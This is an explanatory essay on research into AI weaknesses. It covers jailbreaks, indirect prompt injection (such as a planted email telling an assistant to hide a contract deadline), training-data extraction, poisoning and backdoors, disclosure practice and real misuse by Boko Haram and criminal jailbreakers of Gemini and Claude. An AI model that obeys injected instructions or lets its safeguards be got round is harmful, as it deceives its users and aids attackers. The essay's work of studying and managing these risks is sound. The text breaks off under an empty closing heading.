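# Research into the weaknesses of AI models: benefits, misuse, and how to manage both

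## What a weakness in an AI model is and who looks for it

Research into the weaknesses of AI models is the study of how they fail, whether by accident or because someone deliberately makes them fail. Researchers show a model misleading pictures, look for wordings that get past its safety rules, or tamper with the data it learns from, and record what happens. Developers use the findings to repair their products. Buyers, regulators and the public can use them to judge which products to trust, and attackers can read them too.

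Research into the weaknesses of AI models predates ChatGPT by well over a decade. The first attacks that corrupted a learning program's training data targeted software that wrote detection rules for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). That paper is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains, and its title is the academic name for the field. Most of the newer work concerns large language models, which generate text and increasingly act as agents that read files, send messages and run programs on a user's behalf.

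A model is only part of what people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a software system that combines a language model with safety checks, standing instructions and formatting code (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, *Exploiting AI for Attacks*, 2025). A weakness can be in the model or in the surrounding system, and a developer can sometimes make up for a weakness in the model by adding a check outside it.

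The same article separates attacks on AI from attacks that use AI as a tool, which press reports often confuse. One recent case involved both. Amazon researchers found a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and got it to identify vulnerabilities in other software. The way round the safeguards was a weakness in an AI model, but the vulnerabilities Fable 5 identified were ordinary faults in other programs. Using AI to find such faults is a separate field with its own methods and rules.

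### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines four words that people in the field often use loosely. A *flaw* is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Hazard*, the term safety engineers prefer, and *vulnerability*, the term security professionals prefer, both mean "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident".

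In practice, the form separates vulnerabilities from hazards with a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. If so, the flaw is a vulnerability; if it could do harm without anyone intending it, it is a hazard. For example, a pharmacy chatbot that occasionally misstates a dose has a flaw that is a hazard. If a customer takes the wrong dose and falls ill, that is an incident, and the flaw is still there afterwards. If the chatbot also reveals other customers' orders to anyone who phrases the request cleverly, it has a vulnerability, even if nobody has tried this yet.

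Older writing defines these terms differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of a workshop of security and AI specialists, defines a vulnerability in almost the same words that Longpre and colleagues use for a flaw. Counts of "vulnerabilities" from two sources may therefore not measure the same thing.

Because a flaw is defined by reference to policy, whether some behaviour counts as one depends on what the developer promised or what users could reasonably expect. For AI systems, this is often vague. Musser and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that fails to identify a person in sunglasses, who could be attacking the system or just shielding their eyes from the sun. The problem is worse for general-purpose language models because, as *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks and defences,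 argues, they have no single well-defined task to secure. A developer's policy may also cover harmless behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. A technique that gets one of those requests through exposes a flaw, but perhaps no significant harm.

### The main kinds of weakness

Researchers call misleading a model about what it is looking at an evasion attack, or a typographic attack when it uses written labels. For example, if a mug has a handwritten note on it saying "clock", an image classifier may report a clock. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 real photographs containing misleading text. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 models that combine vision and language, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of the same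 weakness in household robots. Results varied widely between models, and those with a larger language component did better.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In a mild example adapted from Schröer and colleagues, a user persuades an email assistant to summarise the last three messages, despite its instructions never to disclose earlier messages. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one forbidden behaviour like this. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and developers worry far more about it because an attacker can reuse it through every step of a long task.

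Agents bring a different problem called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In one test from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A marketing message in the inbox contains text telling the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a tidy summary and misses the deadline. The user is the victim of this attack and may never find out about it, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker.

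Models can also reveal their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim book text from commercial models, without a jailbreak in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. This raises copyright concerns for books, and would raise privacy concerns for a model trained on medical records.

An outsider can copy a model without seeing its inner workings. For example, someone can send a spam filter enough messages, record how it classifies each one, and train an imitation on the results. Besides being theft, this gives an attacker a copy on which to practise attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained one model to imitate another using only its answers to harmless questions, and found that jailbreaks developed on the imitation then worked better against the original.

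Poisoning happens while the model is still learning. Someone who slips a shop's advertisements into a spam filter's training data, labelled "wanted mail", may get that shop's advertisements through for as long as the filter is in use. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning, in which the poisoned examples teach the model to misbehave only when a particular pattern appears. Ordinary testing of the finished model can easily miss a backdoor, because a test would have to happen to include the pattern.

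### How these weaknesses differ from software bugs

An attack on a language model may work once and fail the next time with the same wording, whereas a conventional bug usually behaves the same way each time someone supplies the input that triggers it. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents read. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same models.

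A safeguard that stops most attempts can still fail against a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At 0.5% per attempt, that chance is about 5% after ten attempts, 39% after a hundred and over 99% after a thousand. At 8.5%, it is 59% after ten. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. The contestants could also see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom can. The contest rates therefore don't predict success rates in daily use, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update that November, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten tries. The number of attempts in a test matters as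 much as the outcome, so failing to break a model in five attempts is only weak evidence that it is secure.

Models from different companies can also share weaknesses, whereas a coding error normally affects only one firm's program unless other firms use the same component. In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Contestants could reuse a trick on several models, which may inflate these figures, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier contest, also found high transfer and likewise concluded that different developers' systems may fail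 together. Angell and colleagues offer a partial explanation: a jailbreak transfers more readily when it is strong on the original model and the two models represent text internally in similar ways.

Musser and colleagues were more doubtful about transfer in 2023. They warned that attacks might not carry over even between versions of one model if a company constantly retrains it or adapts copies to local data. Both views can be right, since attacks transfer often enough that a tester who breaks one model should suspect that others are vulnerable, but not so reliably that the others can go untested.

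Weaknesses in AI models are also harder to repair than bugs in ordinary software, which a programmer can often fix by correcting a faulty line. A model may have no such line, because the weakness arises from the interaction between the training data and the training method. Retraining is expensive and can make the model worse at its ordinary work, so Musser and colleagues expected developers to reduce such weaknesses more often than remove them. Vassilev and colleagues contrast the field with cryptography, where designers can prove a scheme secure under stated conditions; developers mostly use defences for AI models because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

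Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is an example of a good outcome under these conditions. The company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% applies only to that technique, and the company says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 supports this view, since the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. However, finding a jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one system and over 7 hours with another released six months later. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute saw much less progress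 elsewhere.

Weaknesses are hardest to manage in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, and that a fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. This admission carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls the spread of risk from released weights irreversible.

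Old copies of ordinary software also stay in circulation, but a hospital that runs an unpatched program is the potential victim, so it has a strong reason to update. So does a company whose open-weight agent is vulnerable to hidden instructions. Someone who wants a model's help in doing harm, however, has no reason to install a safer version and can cheaply remove the safeguards from the old one.

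### Who does the research

Longpre and colleagues arrange testers by their distance from the developer: in-house staff, then outsiders under contract, then independents.

In-house teams have the best access and can fix what they find. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. But a serious finding by an in-house team may delay its own employer's launch, and colleagues who built a system together tend to overlook the same things. Contracted testers can notice what those colleagues miss. They earn fees and often get early access, but they depend on the client for the next contract and usually for permission to publish.

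Government institutes test on the public's behalf. The UK institute has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of one of its teams describes finding attacks on OpenAI and Anthropic systems, reporting them and helping to fix them. The institute gains first-hand evidence for policy, but it needs developers' cooperation to test safeguards before release, and they could withdraw it. Its published comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours does not name the two systems, which protects the developer of the weaker one but prevents buyers from telling which it is.

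Academics gain publications and a reputation, and can report results that no developer would have commissioned. But the commercial models they study change without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a few months later. The team that extracted book text had to limit its work to a fixed period and a number of books it could afford.

Hobbyists work for curiosity, reputation and sometimes money. The competition on hidden instructions offered $40,000 in prizes, an average of less than $90 per contestant. A few hobbyists are exceptionally good. Of the five families of attack that worked most widely, four came from one contestant each. Hobbyists also have the least protection. They have permission to attack a model in a contest or a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses), but typing the same prompts into an ordinary account may break the terms of service.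 That could lead to a ban or, in principle, a lawsuit or prosecution, unless a safe harbour (a promise or law that shields good-faith researchers) covers the hobbyist. Some bounties are open only by invitation, and many exclude problems such as bias and misinformation.

These groups overlap. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes all helped write the competition paper, and developers co-sponsored a contest that ranked their own models. The organisers sensibly hid the models' names from contestants, but readers still have to check who funded and wrote a study to judge how independent its findings are.

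### From permission to retesting

Well-run testing begins with permission that specifies which systems the testers may attack, what methods they may use, and what they must do with any sensitive material they find. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a researcher can attack a downloaded copy on a private machine without accessing anyone else's service.

Researchers then run the tests and record the exact model version, its settings and every attempt, including the failures. The results are graded on whether the attack worked and on how much its success matters, two questions that are easy to confuse. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge scored whether its reply to the user kept the attack hidden. The industry is still drafting a common scale for how much a successful attack matters.

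The testers next report to whoever can fix the problem, which may mean several companies if the technique also works on other developers' models. The competition's organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the two government institutes. Longpre and colleagues observe that people instead post many jailbreaks straight to social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

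Repair and publication come next, and retesting should happen both before and after publication. Before Anthropic announced its new classifier, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards, so the claim of improvement did not rest on the company's word alone. The competition's organisers published their testing software but held back most of the attacks, releasing 95 that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. They aim to repeat the exercise every quarter with new scenarios and current models, because a defence that stops last year's attacks may be untested against newer ones.

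## Judging the good a finding does

Discovering a weakness helps the public only if somebody acts on the discovery. The developer may repair the fault before an attacker exploits it, and other developers may look for the same fault in their own models. Buyers and regulators may learn which systems are weak, and scientists may learn why models fail. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, because a finding can lead to one without the others. For example, if a developer fixes a jailbreak in secret, users are safer, but buyers don't learn that the model was vulnerable.

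### Repair before exploitation

To show that a repair prevented harm, a developer would have to establish that the attack worked before the change, that it and its close variants fail afterwards, and that no attacker had already used it. The benefit also depends on what would have happened without the report. Suppose that a fault would cause harm $H$ if exploited, that an attacker would have found it with probability $p$ before the developer fixed it anyway, and that the repair stops a fraction $r$ of attacks. The expected benefit is then $p \times r \times H$. If the harm is a million dollars, the chance 20% and the repair 90% effective, the finding saves 180,000 dollars on average. Nobody can measure $p$ precisely, but the benefit is proportional to it. Finding a fault that took experts months with privileged access may therefore do less good than finding a simple trick that an amateur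 would have posted online within a week.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a repair to ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked the product with permission and found two vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless, but then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the whole chain worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, but the paper does not give the chain's success rate after the repair.

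The UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. Some reports concerned simple configuration errors that let harmful material in or out unchecked.

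Testers from the UK AI Security Institute had two advantages that a criminal would lack: they could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures, so a dozen reports can't be counted as a dozen prevented attacks. By the end, however, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. According to OpenAI, the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration but adds no measurements.

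Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers. In early versions, false annotations in the text could get harmful material past the classifier entirely, and Anthropic patched that weakness. After the discovery of a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that technique. The restructuring could do much more good than a patch because it may stop attacks nobody has tried yet, but Anthropic gives no before-and-after figures for either change.

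Private security firms have prompted repairs too. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) covers a flaw that the firm Radware found in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could have let attackers take data from Gmail accounts connected to the service. Another firm, Zenity, told OpenAI on June 4, 2026, about a way to plant a hidden agent that took instructions from an attacker by email, and OpenAI had fixed the fault by June 8, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI also searches for such faults itself. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for ways to hijack the company's browser agent before criminals find them.

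In a more recent case, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026. It then measured how many tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, an attacker could complete with the best jailbreak. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

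The zero applies to that one attack. In every round of testing that OpenAI describes, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific ones the institute had reported by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The repairs made the known attacks less useful, but anyone with comparable skill and access could probably have found a replacement. These testers again had inside information, so it is harder to say how quickly a criminal would have found one.

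Findings about a model's weaknesses can stay useful after the model is out of date. OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from previous rounds to check that old faults had not returned. It also built on the safeguards of GPT-5.6, which it had improved using universal jailbreaks from its automated searches. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra also had new safety training, so the old findings account for only part of the improvement.

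Most of these accounts come from the company that made the repair, and companies choose which cases to publish. Testers sometimes corroborate the accounts. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a computer scientist at the UK institute describes companies trying to fix what the institute finds and reporting back. Reports that don't lead to a repair are less visible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe one in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

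A fix can also block one attack without removing the underlying weakness. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple but odd instruction made ChatGPT emit text it had memorised in training, including some people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about 200 dollars. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* in November. The news site 404 Media soon reported that ChatGPT was warning people who tried the instruction that they might be breaking the terms of use. The researchers had pointed out that blocking one instruction does not remove the memorised text. The extraction of books described earlier suggests that memorisation was still a problem across the industry in 2026.

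### Repairs by other developers

A finding about one company's model can protect another company's users if the second company hears of it, tests its own product and changes that product in response. Proof of this benefit would therefore have to come from the second company, or from someone who tested its product before and after the change.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface, for under 20 dollars. This layer turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next word, and the researchers worked out its contents from a large collection of those scores. They told every company they knew to be vulnerable. The layer was only a small part of each model, and nobody could have run a copy of the model from it, but the research led two competitors,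 OpenAI and Google, to change their interfaces to make the attack harder.

Findings usually don't reach every developer who could use them. Longpre and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Developers can also share findings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to do so. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public information about how much members use this agreement. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many repairs the agreement has produced.

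Companies can share defences as well as attacks. Anthropic partnered with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that detects requests for help with nuclear weapons. The company announced in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it would share its approach with the Forum so that others could build something similar. The announcement shows willingness to share, but better evidence of benefit would be another developer reporting that it had adopted the approach and publishing how well it worked.

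### Information for buyers and regulators

Findings can also help people choose between systems. The evidence of this would be a changed decision, such as a hospital picking a different model, an insurer demanding stronger safeguards, or a developer with a poor result improving its product before the next comparison. Unlike the UK institute's anonymous comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) names two leading models that withstood attack and two that were broken for under $300 each. A buyer can act on a result like that, but someone would still have to check whether buyers do. Audits of commercial face-analysis software are an encouraging precedent, since some companies reduced their error rates after outsiders published them.

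Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The finding clearly changed a government decision, but whether the public benefited depends on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do with other tools, and on what legitimate users lost while access was shut down.

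### Knowledge of why models fail

Some findings matter mainly for what they teach. Critics of jailbreak research have objected that in its standard example, a chatbot giving instructions for a bomb, the instructions are usually too naive to be useful. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, answer that the developer meant the guardrail to hold, so breaking it is a security failure whether or not the instructions are useful. They argue that studying such failures while the harm is modest prepares developers for more powerful models.

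The critics' objection has weakened since then. The jailbreaks that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve the model's ability on tests of offensive cybersecurity, so jailbreaks no longer produce only poor answers, at least in that field. But Qi and colleagues also assume that lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. A long list of successful prompts is poor evidence of that. Better evidence would be an explanation that correctly predicts failures in untested models, or a defence that blocks attacks it was not built for. Angell and colleagues provide a modest example of such an explanation. They found that jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations, which a developer can use to guess which models share a weakness.

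The 2023 extraction of ChatGPT's training data was scientifically useful in a different way, because its lesson about testing applies beyond ChatGPT. The odd instruction made ChatGPT emit memorised text about 150 times as often as in normal use, so anyone who had tested the model only by chatting with it would have badly underestimated how much it had memorised.

### Whether finding weaknesses builds trust

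Companies and governments often say that finding weaknesses builds trust. OpenAI writes that outside analysis of its security "builds accountability and trust" but offers no data. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives building trust as an aim of publishing test results. The aim is reasonable, but the factsheet does not measure whether publishing the results achieves it.

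People's trust in an AI system is different from its trustworthiness, which is how far it deserves that trust. If a company quietly repairs a serious fault, the system becomes more trustworthy, but people's trust in it doesn't change. If a company advertises how long outsiders spent testing its product, people may trust it more even if the testers kept breaking it. OpenAI, for instance, mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards. That figure measures effort, and readers would need the results to judge how reassuring it is.

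There is little direct experimental evidence on how disclosing jailbreaks affects trust, and the closest well-known experiments concern other kinds of fault. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Across five experiments, people who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. If people react to news of AI faults in the same way, disclosure could make them trust a good system less than it deserves.

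A short explanation may soften this reaction. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students on an online course in which students marked each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower mark than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read a short explanation of how the adjustment worked. Giving them more detail eroded trust again. A company that announces a fault and only wants to keep people's trust might therefore do better to explain the repair briefly than to publish everything it knows.

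Outside approval seems to raise trust in AI systems. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. A label certifying that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's stated trust and willingness to use the system, particularly where the stakes were high. These results don't show that labelled systems are better, and a careless auditor's label might well persuade people just as effectively.

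None of these studies gives an effect size that would apply to disclosing a jailbreak. A more relevant experiment would give people either a secure assistant or an insecure one, tell some of them what outside testers had found and whether the developer had fixed it, and record what they were willing to entrust to the assistant. Disclosure would have succeeded if it widened the gap between what people would entrust to the secure assistant and what they would entrust to the insecure one. A rise in average trust could mean only that people had become more willing to use the insecure assistant.

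The value of a finding also depends on what people trust the system to do. Qi and colleagues note that safety training can reduce accidental harm even when it fails against a determined attacker. If an expert spent seven hours getting forbidden chemistry out of a chatbot, people who use it to plan meals have little reason to trust its recipes less. But a prompt injection should matter a great deal to anyone who lets an agent read their email.

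### Attacks that protect people from AI systems

Fixing a weakness in an AI system can do harm when the people it watches or judges have good reason to resist it. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that face recognition software cannot tell a masked protester from a masked bank robber, and that security specialists tend to call both attackers. People subject to such a system usually had no say in its purchase, and opting out may be difficult. Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the internet to identify strangers, required people to send it a picture of their government ID to opt out.

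Several kinds of attack can help people in this position. A photographer who documents a demonstration can alter the pictures slightly before posting them, so that software is less likely to detect the faces. Someone who suspects that a company used their photograph to build a face recognition system can use membership inference, an attack that estimates whether a given record was in the training data. They may then be able to bring a court case. Researchers can try to reconstruct a lender's model to find out whether it rejects applicants because of their race or gender. If the developer blocks these attacks, the system becomes more robust, but the people it affects lose a means of protection or redress.

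Albert and colleagues also worry about escalation. In their scenario, a state uses face recognition against peaceful protesters, who put on masks. The state adopts software that works on masked faces, so the protesters switch to specially patterned clothing and later to printed glasses. Eventually the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk, which leaves everyone under closer surveillance than before. The sequence is hypothetical, but most of its steps rely on techniques that researchers had already published.

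"Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning" proposes that vendors refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against protesters, but it concedes that voluntary measures have struggled to prevent abuses of commercial spyware. The argument does not make every evasion technique beneficial, because a bank robber can use the same techniques as a protester. Before counting a repair as a benefit, a researcher should ask who runs the system, what they use it for, and whether the people affected have any other way to challenge it.

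In 2020 Shan, Wenger and colleagues introduced Fawkes, a program that makes barely visible changes to people's photographs before they post them, so that face recognition systems trained on the photographs learn the wrong features. They reported protection above 95%, but later research casts doubt on how long it lasts. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2022) identified a basic problem with this approach. People cannot update the copies of their posted pictures that others have collected, whereas a company can keep those copies and try again with better software. The researchers also found that newer recognition models could defeat the protection even when the models' developers had not tried to.

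Wearers can change their glasses and clothing when these stop working, which is an advantage over altered photographs. But anyone who keeps video footage of them can run better software on it years later.

Artists face the same difficulty. Glaze, which some of the researchers behind Fawkes released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it fails to imitate the artist's style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools and found that easy, ordinary image processing greatly weakened all of them. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) detected pictures treated with Nightshade, a related tool, with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove much of the protection.

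Temporary protection can still be useful. A protester may need to avoid recognition for only one afternoon, and a tool that makes imitation harder may deter people who would have copied an artist casually. But an artist whose portfolio will be online for decades needs protection that lasts. Artists who believe that a broken tool works may also post pictures they would otherwise have kept private, so the researchers who broke Glaze helped artists by telling them it didn't work, even though would-be imitators could read the same paper.

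## Judging the harm a finding can do

Before an attacker can use a finding to cause harm, they have to learn of the weakness and reproduce the attack. The attack then has to give them uplift, meaning something that other available tools don't already offer. Finally, they have to complete the rest of the crime, such as buying materials, getting into a building or moving stolen money. A finding can also do harm without an attacker, through official overreaction (arguably the case with the suspension of Fable 5) or through accidents during testing.

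### The chain from finding to injury

Every step has to succeed, so the chance of an injury is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a jailbreak that makes a chatbot help with dangerous laboratory work, and one person who wants to misuse it. This person has a 50% chance of hearing about the jailbreak before the developer blocks it and a 60% chance of getting it to work. There is a 10% chance that the answers contain something important that the person couldn't have found elsewhere, and a 2% chance that the person then finishes the job. The chance of an injury is

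$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.0006$$

or 6 in 10,000. If someone posted the jailbreak so widely that the first two steps became certain, the chance would rise only to 2 in 1,000, because the laboratory work would still stop nearly everyone. Online fraud is different. If the last step had a 50% chance of success and the other numbers stayed the same, the total would be 1.5%, which is 25 times as high.

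A small chance that one person will succeed can still be a serious risk. A thousand people, each with a 6 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury, would together cause 0.6 injuries on average, and a single success with a contagious disease could kill more people than any fraud. The steps also tend to get easier together, since an organised group is likely to be better than a lone amateur at every step.

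A jailbreak may give plotters more than technical knowledge. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research group GovAI, points out that future AI could also make plotters harder to detect, by advising them on how to avoid getting caught or by reducing their need to contact other people for help. An estimate of the jailbreak's harm that counts only better bomb-making advice would leave this out.

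Uplift also depends on which other models the attacker can use. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* covers tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which three in five models failed. If a model that fails such a test gives advice as good as a stricter model's, breaking the stricter model's safeguards gives the attacker little extra help.

### Boko Haram

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite two examples of real misuse to support their case for better reporting channels. In one, Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgency, reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. The claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members.

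The study supports the claim, although much of the training came from outside the group. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, foreign jihadist operatives visited the Islamic State-aligned faction between 2023 and 2025. They brought laptops and showed selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session drew 30 to 50 people. The rival faction got training through other contacts. Both factions then set up their own AI units, which trained more commanders. Each unit had between five and 20 people, according to ASIS International. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves.

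Besides jailbreaking, interviewees mentioned deceptive prompts and multiple accounts (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure the size of these gains, and does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. The evidence is former members' recollections, and the study did not test whether their methods would work against the latest safeguards.

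AI advice sometimes went badly wrong. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

Juelich told the Washington Examiner that Boko Haram used AI as an "operational assistant" for everyday problems (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). This fits the forecast in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Cumulative gains can still kill people, but they are hard to trace to any one jailbreak. The commanders learned their techniques from the foreign trainers. Nobody has established where the trainers learned them, or whether published research played a part.

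### Russian-speaking criminals

The other example is that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. At least two investigations from 2026 fit this description, though in both cases investigators know that the people involved speak Russian but not whether they are Russian.

Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a fraudster who posed as an American patriot on the messaging service Telegram. The evidence is firmer than interviews because he accidentally exposed his working files. He got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini with a false pretext, which the software saved between sessions. Gemini then wrote his posts, managed his servers and helped him guess passwords. He broke into 29 website administrators' accounts and at least one company, and emptied at least one cryptocurrency wallet. His planned investment scam made no meaningful money.

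Trend Micro also credits the jailbroken model with helping him reach about 17,000 subscribers, but he started the channel in 2021 and began using AI only in September 2025, so some of those subscribers probably came before the jailbreak. The model most clearly helped by saving labour, since one person did work that would previously have taken a team. Trend Micro does not link his technique to any published research, so its source is unknown.

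In the second case, someone called Trim built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models, according to Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026). Trim had appeared on a Russian-language crime forum on March 13, 2026, and shared methods that supposedly bypassed Claude Opus's safeguards, according to the security firm Cato, as reported in the University of Hong Kong's *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude to Turn into an AI-Powered Penetration Testing Platform* (2026).

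Cyber Security News also advises readers to treat cautiously the claim that Trim used a modified copy of the standing instructions for Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June, so its instructions are unlikely to be the source of methods that Trim was sharing in March. The origin of those methods is also unknown, but Trim's posts show that criminals teach each other.

### Wider evidence of misuse

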